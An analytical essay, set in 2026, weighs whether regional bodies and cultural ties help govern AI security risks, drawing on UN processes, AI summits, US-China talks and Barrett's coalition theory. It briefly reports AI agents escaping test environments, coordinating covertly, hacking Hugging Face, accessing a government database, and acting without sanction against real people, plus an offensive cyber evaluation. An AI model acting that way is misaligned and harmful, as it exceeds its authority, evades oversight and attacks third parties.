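# Regional and multilateral governance of AI security risks, and whether cultural ties help

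## The claim and the terms it uses

Regional governance of AI security risks means rules or joint measures that a group of neighbouring states adopts to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Its advocates offer it as an alternative, or at least a supplement, to global talks, which have produced many statements of principle on AI and few binding rules. Part of its appeal comes from an older idea that peoples who share a language, a religion or a history trust each other more readily, and so keep their bargains. Many versions of the case treat ease of agreement and effectiveness as one question, but neighbours may well find it easier to agree and their agreement may still do little about the danger.

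A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives some idea of that danger. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months preparing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak path for models to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave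 the models extra access at the start. The figures therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. They better indicate what someone could do after stealing the model or building an equal one without safeguards.

AI's effect on cyber attacks has been less dramatic outside the laboratory, though this is changing. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited old weaknesses, often with cheap open models.

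The developer of a model like this can make rules for it, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. National governments can also make rules, and IGCC's *For the future of AI governance, look to Asia* shows how unevenly they have done so. A White House order of June 2026 relies on voluntary engagement with developers, while a California statute in force since January already provides for incident reports. But an attacker can sit in one country, rent servers in a second and break into a hospital in a third. Holding back one company's model also doesn't delay the risk for long. AISI found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier.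 These problems explain the interest in rules between states, though there is disagreement about which states should take part.

### What counts as an AI security risk

An AI security risk is the danger that an AI system causes large-scale harm through attack, misuse, theft, military accident or loss of human control. Zero Energy is an example of an attack. Misuse covers other deliberate harm, such as help in making a biological weapon, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology capabilities as well as cyber ones. Theft means copying a trained model to run it without its owner's restrictions. A military accident might begin when an automated warning system mistakes an exercise for an assault. AISI saw a case of loss of control in its own work in 2026, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

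The worst of these dangers are concentrated in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Fraud doesn't require a frontier model and is a borderline case under the definition. A single faked video is an ordinary crime, but Khazanah Research Institute's *Malaysia's role in AI safety in Southeast Asia* describes scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia that have adopted AI. The scam trade caused losses of $18–37 billion in 2023, though it is unclear how much of that AI added, and it relies on the forced labour of more than 200,000 trafficked people, by one estimate. Biased hiring software, copyright and lost jobs fall outside the definition, so a regional AI policy can be detailed without addressing security.

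### Regional bodies, multilateral processes and small coalitions

A regional body is a standing organisation that limits its membership mainly by geography. The usual example in arguments for regional governance is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven members. A multilateral process is a negotiation open in principle to all states, usually through the United Nations. Examples are the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* traces to a 2025 resolution. A small coalition is a group of states that come together for shared interest or capability, wherever they are. Such groups are also called "minilateral", and *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* credits like-minded ones with an instrumental role in setting norms.

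A small coalition can include countries from several regions. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and, possibly, a new international institution. *如何看待AI治理“第三条道路”的探索* (2026), a *Global Times* article by a researcher at a Chinese state think tank, carried by the portal China.com.cn, treats this as Europe's version of what ASEAN is doing. But the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission, and the countries include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore, so the signatories did not come together because they share a region. The call also addresses every level of governance, with separate requests to companies, to governments and regional organisations,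 and to UN members.

Some organisations are hard to classify. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is nominally regional because its members come from around the Pacific, but they include the United States, China and Chile. The Bennett Institute (2025), which praises APEC's practical style of cooperation on AI, puts the members' share of world output at 62%. If APEC succeeds, that is therefore poor evidence about cooperation between neighbours. The Council of Europe, a human-rights and legal organisation separate from the European Union, has European members but opens some of its treaties to other countries. The United States and Japan have both joined its 2001 convention on cybercrime. It is sensible to classify the Council by its members and each treaty by who may join. If the cybercrime convention succeeds outside Europe, that is then evidence that a good treaty can work beyond the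 region that produced it, and only weak evidence for regionalism.

### Cultural ties and what travels with them

Cultural ties are the language, religion, customs, stories or historical identity that two populations share. Cultural distance is a numerical measure of how much two populations differ in language, religion, values or ancestry. Researchers need such a number to compare hundreds of pairs of countries, but the choice of which traits to include can change which pairs look close.

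Cultural ties usually coincide with other reasons to cooperate. Countries with a common language are often near each other, trade heavily, have similar systems of government and fear the same enemies, and any of those could explain why they cooperate. A few cases help separate these factors. North and South Korea share a border, a language and many centuries of history, but neither would rely on the other's promises for its security. The members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share a language even though oceans separate some of them, and in June 2026 they warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. But they have also been allies for decades, so even this case doesn't show the effect of language alone.

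ASEAN is an odd example of a region with cultural ties. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* notes that its members have little in common politically, economically or in their level of development, and that their majority religions include Islam, Buddhism and Catholicism. If ASEAN builds trust, its members' long habit of meeting and consulting seems a better explanation than common culture.

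A shared political system is a separate basis for cooperation. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called for a worldwide coalition of democracies on AI. Taiwan News published a narrower proposal for cooperation among three advanced East Asian democracies, including Taiwan and South Korea. That proposal is based as much on shared interests as on political system. Each of the three wants to become the third major power in AI, so each has reason to keep its own rules light, and cooperation offers a way to avoid doing so.

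*Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) reports that Spain's national AI strategy clusters with those of both Latin America and the European Union, while the American and Chinese strategies cluster with no other country's. Spain's similarity to Latin America may reflect shared language and history. But countries with similar strategies don't necessarily trust one another on security. Officials who bring up culture in regional AI talks may also mean something other than ties between countries. Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN's vision for co-creating AI* describes ministers who wanted AI models to reflect local cultures, so that American or Chinese values would not shape them by default.

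### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for the regional route on AI security looks like this:

1. Global talks on AI security have stalled.
2. Small groups of neighbours agree faster than the world as a whole.
3. Cultural ties raise trust between states, trust being the expectation that a partner will keep an agreement even when breaking it would pay.
4. The rules that neighbours make reduce AI security risk.

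If all four premises hold, governments that worry about AI security should put much of their effort into their own regions. The third premise supports the second and helps explain why an agreement might last, but a regionalist could drop it and rely on the small number of countries involved. The fourth is essential to the security argument, because without it the other premises show only that regional agreements can be reached quickly.

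Published arguments defend parts of this chain. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise (CIPE), an American organisation that promotes private business, argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that AI governance at the global level has "largely stalled". She points to India's AI Impact Summit, which had just produced more voluntary commitments. She thinks regional bodies such as ASEAN already seem better equipped to build trust and lower the cost of compliance. These claims amount to premise one and much of premise two. But she asks which level of governance best serves competitiveness, especially in emerging economies where firms do not know what rules to expect. CIPE's notice of the article, *The Case for Regional AI Governance* (2026), calls the approach behind it market-oriented.

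Tomar sees it as an advantage of regional governance that it can "largely focus on market creation and less on constraints". Security rules are constraints, because they require a developer to test before release or forbid release altogether. If regional bodies agree quickly because they avoid such rules, their speed in writing trade-friendly guidance doesn't show how quickly they would agree to forbid anything, and Tomar does not claim that it does.

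*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, comes closer to a security argument. It claims that superpower rivalry has stalled global rules while regional blocs move fast enough "to make rules stick". 虎嗅网's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese summary published on the news site Huxiu in September, gives the reasoning. Washington is organising a network of trusted allies and Beijing a state-led alternative. Amodei's coalition of democracies would first have to settle whether countries such as Turkey and India belong, whereas ASEAN and the Pacific Islands Forum already exist. Global summits on AI safety have issued communiqués, while the European Union passed a comprehensive and binding AI law within a few years. The article takes this as a sign that fewer members with closer positions legislate faster.

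The article then proposes putting AI rules into trade agreements, so that a state that breaks them risks losing access to a market. Its model is the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia, which names AI as an area of cooperation and has binding terms on data flows. ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a treaty-level text, is to include AI provisions. The article concedes that a dominant economy can shape a regional group's standards to suit itself, and that a patchwork of rules would burden developers who work across borders. It argues that regional dysfunction is still more manageable than global dysfunction.

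Trade leverage is the article's strongest idea, but it is barely a regional one. Singapore and Australia are usually placed in different regions, and the CPTPP, the wider pact to which the article would extend the model, includes Canada, Peru and Britain. The European comparison has a similar weakness. The EU has a parliament, a court and the power to fine companies, and ASEAN has none of these, so the EU's AI law may owe more to those institutions than to how many members the EU has or how close they are.

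Two other versions deal with harm more directly. The Malaysian Khazanah institute wants Southeast Asian states to monitor incidents and share data on them, and expects a bloc of 700 million people to bargain better with large technology companies. The *Global Times* article, a reply to the Lowy piece, adds that neighbours can split the cost of safety evaluations and extend their existing police cooperation. Its example is a fraud in which criminals fake a video in one country, post it on a platform in another and move the money to a third. But the article also argues that regional work should feed into UN talks, and warns that closed or competing regional regimes would fragment the rules further. It is partly advocacy, since it contrasts Chinese openness with American pressure to choose sides.

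None of these writers bases the case on common culture. Tomar mentions that rules can suit regional languages, and the Lowy article relies on similar positions, which is closer to shared interest. Premise three is therefore a reconstruction from general ideas about trust between nations, and it needs support from evidence outside AI policy.

### What could test each premise

Readers can test the first premise against the negotiating record, which shows which texts governments adopted, who signed them, whether the terms are binding, and whether anyone monitors compliance. The test means little until "stalled" is defined, because talks that produce no enforceable rule may still produce shared science or regular meetings. The number of countries involved is not the main obstacle if ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) is right that hopes for a global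 approach depend on the United States and China, which each see the other as the problem.

Formal theory about group size bears on the second premise, as do statistical comparisons of regional and global organisations. Much of the theory concerns free riding, which means benefiting from others' precautions without taking one's own. A fair comparison has to match rules of similar strictness, since a voluntary guide will nearly always arrive before a treaty. It also has to include small coalitions. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that seven weeks after the Finnish call, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents. If groups like that move as fast as ASEAN does, then small size explains the speed, rather than geography.

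Surveys, and experiments with real money at stake, can measure whether people trust strangers from culturally close countries more. Neither method studies governments, which can consult intelligence services and lawyers before trusting anyone. Statistical studies of war and cultural distance cover states, but they must separate the effect of culture from the effects of borders, trade and regime type. The value of trust also depends on verification, which means checking by inspection, testing or monitoring that a party does what it promised. When checking is easy, a state can sign an agreement with a partner it does not trust.

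The fourth premise is the hardest to test directly, because regional AI rules are too new to have a long record of preventing harm. We have to rely instead on case histories of regional arms control and of cybercrime treaties. These need to cover modest steps as well as prohibitions. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, are modest steps that lower the chance of misreading a rival. Two neighbours with troops on a shared border can gain from a hotline whatever the rest of the world does.

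Keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands may instead be a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level is set by the least careful participant. If so, ten strict neighbours gain little if an eleventh country, or a laboratory on another continent, is lax. Outside pressure can also limit neighbours' choices. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes a draft American letter to the partners in Pax Silica, a US-led technology grouping, with the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

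## Whether global talks on AI security have stalled

Governments discuss AI in many forums. In 2024 a UN advisory body pointed to hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but found no comprehensive global framework for putting them into practice. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) followed the talks to mid-2025 and similarly concluded that states keep the decisions for themselves and adopt soft law, meaning promises that no court or inspector can enforce.

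Talks on AI can be active but still stalled. Talks on security could produce an agreed account of the dangers, a regular forum for discussing them, a way for governments to warn each other about incidents, and limits on what developers may build or release, with some means of checking compliance. By December 2026, governments had made some progress on all of these except the limits and the checking.

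### What the UN's panel and dialogue can do

The General Assembly created both bodies with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write a yearly report, which under the resolution must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell governments how serious a danger looks but not what to do about it. The panel does not cover military uses, and the resolution gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's data.

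The panel can still publish findings that are awkward for powerful companies. In September 2026 it published an account of a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents that had broken out of their test environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Such accounts are a modest contribution, but governments can hardly negotiate about loss of control without some shared record of cases.

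The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments, in which companies, academics and civil society also take part. It does not negotiate binding texts. The first cycle began in September 2025, included months of consultations on several continents, and ended with a two-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the cycle produced an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September.

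The summary sets out where governments broadly agree and which gaps remain. One prominent theme was protecting children from AI-related harm, which is important but mostly a different subject from AI security. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, but even if they succeed, these understandings will fall far short of rules.

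### What the summits left behind

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), the same year.

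The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting a limit on dangerous AI models. Sixteen companies promised to define the threshold at which a model's risks would be too great, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them. A group of governments also agreed to link their safety institutes.

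At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which China and India signed. India's summit a year later produced the voluntary commitments that Tomar cites as evidence of a stall. The official names reflect a drift in subject, from the "Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "Action Summit" in Paris and the "Impact Summit" in India. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

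The lasting results are therefore a scientific report and a few technical institutes, which have done more than the declarations themselves. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) concludes that smaller meetings should try out solutions, which governments can then take to bigger gatherings. Its main examples are groups of scientists from many countries, including China, whose work rivals can accept because it seems less political, so the paper supports small groups but gives little support for regional ones in particular.

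### September 2026 in New York

Governments' interest in AI has grown. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The secretary-general named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Türkiye's president, made the most ambitious proposal. He urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI and called a common legal framework "long overdue". Unlike anything from the summits or the Dialogue, a convention would bind the states that ratified it. But other speeches that week, collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), suggest that agreeing on a text would be hard. Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape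 the rules. Argentina's Javier Milei promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. Nigeria's vice-president said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia".

These disagreements don't follow regional lines neatly. Nigeria objected to a focus on risk, while South Africa asked for an African role in making the rules. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that a slowdown must not let a few countries or companies control access. Bangladesh, which is also in South Asia, mainly wanted technology and training, as many poorer countries did. A regional negotiation would avoid some of these disagreements, but quite a few would remain.

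On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the issue falls within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

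The guests made fairly practical suggestions. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to evaluate frontier models and verify what states and developers say about them.

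The governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister wanted states to write rules together under the UN and build a global mechanism, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. China's ambassador called for solidarity and equal weight for development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

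The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. After those speeches from the United States and Russia, a binding resolution on frontier AI looks very unlikely. The meeting was a briefing, so there was no resolution to vote on.

### Chatham House's explanation of the deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper published six months earlier for the London think tank Chatham House, gives the fullest account of why the talks produce so little. It calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions and attributes this to four barriers.

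The United States and China both have reasons to resist a treaty. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States could restrain them by domestic law and has no reason to do so by treaty. China can't accept verification that would give outsiders access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or to how it was trained. Each country also hopes that more advanced AI will bring a strategic advantage the other can't match. Other countries don't take the lead instead, because many depend on one of the two for technology and put access to it ahead of strict rules.

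The argument about China seems stronger than the one about the United States. US law can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, and US officials worry about Chinese models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has called some of them "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them. The US government therefore has a reason to want some international limits, at least on other countries, though it may want a lead in AI more.

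Weak institutions are the second barrier. The UN usually works by consensus, so its texts are limited to what the most reluctant members will accept. It also lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up with AI, and budget cuts are making this worse. American withdrawals from the World Health Organization and from climate accords have weakened the wider multilateral system.

The third is the gap between companies and the officials who might regulate them. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its safety institute, AISI, £100 million over two years. These sums are not really comparable, since regulators don't need to spend as much to inspect AI systems as companies spend to build them. AISI was still able to build Zero Energy and test two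 of the world's most capable models on it. Access is the more serious problem. Most regulators can't compel a company to reveal its training data, model design or test results, so they rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them examine.

Finally, governments increasingly disagree about facts and values. Trust in scientific institutions has fallen in many democracies, and companies control most of the evidence about their own models. Without a shared estimate of the risk, states can't agree on when to act or whether someone has broken a promise. Chatham House adds that shared values make agreement easier but are in decline. It says that even the United States and Europe now cooperate more for economic benefit, as in Pax Silica, than out of common purpose. The claim that shared values make agreement easier gives premise three some indirect support, though it concerns political principles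 more than language or religion.

Disagreement over facts now looks like the weakest of the four explanations. At the Security Council, governments mostly argued about who should make rules and whether to slow down, not whether frontier AI is dangerous. The UN panel was not yet working when the AI talks first ran into trouble, but its account of the Hugging Face attack has since provided the kind of shared evidence that Chatham House thought was missing.

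#### The verdict on regional bodies

Chatham House lists the UN, the OECD, the G20, the G77 and two regional bodies, the EU and ASEAN, and finds that none "has delivered substantial progress on global AI governance". It also thinks none of them is well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

Global reach is arguably an unfair standard for regional bodies. ASEAN doesn't exist to govern the world, and the EU has passed a binding AI law for its own members. But Chatham House reports that France and Germany, fearing for their competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the general-purpose models that other products build on. It also reports that many countries that might have copied European rules have turned elsewhere, including to other regional bodies. The pressures that hold back global talks therefore also affect regional ones, even in the region with the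 strongest institutions.

#### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House predicts that a substantive and lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt politicians more than coordinating would. Such a crisis might be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a "red line", or a model failure that shows humans have less control than they assumed. The paper draws on earlier emergencies, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, and recommends preparing institutions in advance so that governments can act quickly.

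The events of summer 2026 were a small version of the last scenario. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked another company, and within about ten weeks the Security Council had met and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of incidents. Governments responded with more talk and better communication but no limits, which fits the prediction fairly well. However, the prediction is hard to refute, because if no rules follow an incident, one can always say the incident wasn't bad enough. It also offers little comfort, since the first crisis that is bad enough might be irreversible.

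### The case that talks are working

Supporters of the UN process are more hopeful about the same record. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, argues that the Dialogue lets every country take part on formally equal terms, which the G7, the OECD and the summits cannot do. It accepts that including every country makes agreement harder. Supporters say that a standing forum now exists, with a date for its next meeting, and that countries could eventually bring the results of coalitions and bilateral deals there.

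The claim is reasonable but incomplete. A universal forum is useful for definitions and reporting formats, which work better when more countries use them. It is unlikely to take on anything stricter as long as the United States opposes global governance in principle. However, the Dialogue has completed only one cycle, so its failure to produce a treaty so far isn't good evidence that it never will.

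Governments may already agree on more than their speeches suggest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, finds that four dangers appear on most countries' lists: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. The article acknowledges that the last is the most disputed.

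The article's better evidence is that governments are writing similar rules. South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10²⁶ computing operations in training as a reference point for models that need extra scrutiny. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same figure, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar threshold. Several countries want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. President Trump's June 2026 order provides for voluntary testing, with up to 30 days of government access to a model before release. New York State has a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting.

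These examples show that officials in different countries have had similar ideas, but not that their governments have promised each other anything. Some come from a single company or laboratory, and others from American states, which can't commit the federal government. Parallel rules do make a later agreement easier, since nobody would have to start from nothing, but a country can repeal its own rules whenever they become inconvenient.

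### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have gone a little beyond parallel rules. In May 2026, Bessent announced a plan for a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. On 20 September, in Manhattan, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips, the most contentious part of the AI rivalry. Leaving them out was probably sensible, since a dispute over chips could easily have blocked the rest of the proposal.

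Within a week both governments had confirmed the deal. Their published texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical and set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference was that the American text replaced "AI" with the Trump administration's term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

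The channel is a confidence-building measure, and its value depends on details that neither government has published. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account that spoke to people close to the talks, listed several that the two sides would have to settle: which incidents count, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

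Bessent planned for the dialogue to include more than a hotline. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the APEC summit. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that this covered "any military decisions" but also, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without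 a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Without a joint text, it's hard to know which rule the leaders accepted, or whether they accepted the same one.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. The article suggests that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be the first time the talks addressed actual limits.

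### Which parts have stalled

Premise one is right about binding limits and verification. The global talks have not produced an enforceable limit on training or releasing a frontier model, or a right for foreign inspectors to examine one. "Stalled" may even be too generous, because it suggests that negotiations on such limits had begun. Neither the summits nor the UN Dialogue set out to negotiate them, and Erdoğan's convention is so far only a proposal.

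Shared science and dialogue on AI security have both advanced since 2023, and the pace picked up noticeably in the second half of 2026, so global talks have not stalled in these areas. Anyone who wants governments to understand the dangers, or to warn each other about a runaway model, has no strong reason to give up on them.

The main obstacles to strict global rules are American reluctance and Chinese secrecy, rather than the number of countries in the talks. A regional group that leaves out both countries avoids these obstacles without removing them. The most concrete security arrangement of the year was between the United States and China, rivals on opposite sides of the Pacific with few cultural ties. They seem to have agreed on it because each was worried about what the other's systems might do.

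## Theory on group size and on where the risk comes from

The incident channel between the United States and China had to satisfy only two governments. Theorists of international cooperation have long argued that small numbers make agreement easier, which supports premise two. But the same theory suggests that small groups often achieve little, and that their results depend on whose behaviour creates the danger.

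### Why small groups agree more easily

If every member has to consent, each extra member is another possible veto. Bargaining is also harder in a large group, because each government has to work out what all the others want. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, compares the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of 1914, which many had to resolve. As a group grows, its members' aims usually vary more. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, or that can't tell whether its partners are cheating.

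Punishing cheaters also gets harder as the group grows. Between two countries, retaliation falls only on the cheater. If twenty countries share a benefit and one stops contributing to punish a cheater, it also hurts the eighteen that behaved well. Oye warns that such retaliation can spread cheating instead of containing it.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups tend to undersupply any benefit that non-contributors also enjoy, because each member uses its own resources to contribute but barely changes the total. A small group can escape this problem if one member gains enough to provide the benefit alone, or if a few members can monitor and respond to one another's actions. Repeated dealings also help, since a government that cheats today risks losing years of cooperation. Keohane adds that confidence in old institutions makes new ones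 easier to create, which is an advantage for a body like ASEAN.

Most of these advantages come from small numbers, so a small coalition of distant countries would have them too. But neighbours also deal with each other on many other matters, such as borders, rivers and trade. Oye describes how governments can link a one-off temptation on one issue to continuing dealings on another. A state that hid an AI incident might then find its neighbours less helpful in a trade dispute.

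Keohane also points out that many of the states entitled to join a global negotiation play no significant role in it. A global meeting may therefore be a small group in practice. A regional meeting may also be small but leave out the governments that matter.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or stay in one. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) identifies which agreements could survive without such enforcement. In these agreements, no member can gain by leaving, and the remaining members must want to carry out their threatened punishment if one does. Otherwise, they would renegotiate and forgive the state that left.

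In Barrett's model, each country either cooperates or doesn't. If *z* countries cooperate, each of them receives −*c* + *dz*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating, and every other country receives *bz*. In the simplest case, *b* and *d* are equal, so a country benefits as much from others' cooperation whether or not it cooperates itself. The size of the stable group is then the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*d*.

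Suppose that twenty identical states can each adopt a safeguard at a cost of 3.5, and that each safeguard gives every state a benefit of 1. A state that adopts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If four adopt, each gets a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop too and the leaver would gain nothing.

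Each member gains more in a group of five (1.5) than in a group of four (0.5), but only the group of four is stable. If one of the five leaves, the other four still gain 0.5 each and carry on, while the leaver gets 4 for free. The four could threaten to stop, but the leaver knows they would be hurting themselves. Members of every larger group face the same temptation to leave.

If all twenty states adopted the safeguard, each would gain 16.5, for a total of 330. The group of four produces a total gain of 66, of which its members together get 2 and the sixteen outsiders together get 64. A group this small is feasible here, but it leaves four fifths of the possible gain unrealized.

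The limit comes from the ratio of cost to benefit, so it also applies within a region. With these numbers, an eleven-member body like ASEAN would be too large to sustain cooperation, even though it is smaller than the UN. The four states that did cooperate would not need to be neighbours.

In the model, broad agreements are possible mostly when states have little to gain from them. If the safeguard cost 19.5, all twenty states would join and stay, because if one left, the other nineteen would lose by continuing. But each state would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most.

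Barrett's results also bear on premise three. In one version of the model, he assumes that every state keeps every treaty it signs, and the stable group still has only four members. Such complete trust removes the fear that a partner will sign and then cheat, but a state can still free ride without breaking a promise by never signing. To reduce free riding, cultural ties would have to make governments care about each other's welfare, which is a much stronger requirement than trust.

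The number four is not a forecast, because real states differ enormously in size and in what they have to lose. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) also notes that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas. The mechanism is more general than the number, since a state has a reason to stay out whenever the others would carry on without it.

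### Several small groups at once

Barrett allows for only one agreement, whereas regionalists usually imagine several. In the example, a second group of four would face the same choice as the first. Each member would gain 0.5 from its group's safeguards, on top of whatever the first group provided, and the members would stop providing safeguards if one of them left. Five such groups would cover all twenty states, and every state would gain 16.5.

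This may be the theory's best argument for regional governance, but it is fragile. Each group has to be exactly the right size and has to let its whole arrangement collapse when one member leaves. The other sixteen states would want to prevent that collapse, so they would pay the three remaining members the 0.5 that each would lose by carrying on. The state that left would then go unpunished.

Work on climate treaties is also less encouraging. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model by Osmani and Tol with two agreements instead of one. With many countries, the second agreement adds little because both groups are small compared with the number left outside. If there are few countries, a second group takes in a large share of the remainder, and most countries end up cooperating. Several coalitions would thus help with a regional problem like acid rain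 but hardly with climate change, for which VoxEU suggests negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters. The equivalent for frontier AI would be talks among the few countries that have frontier developers.

### How the kind of risk changes the example

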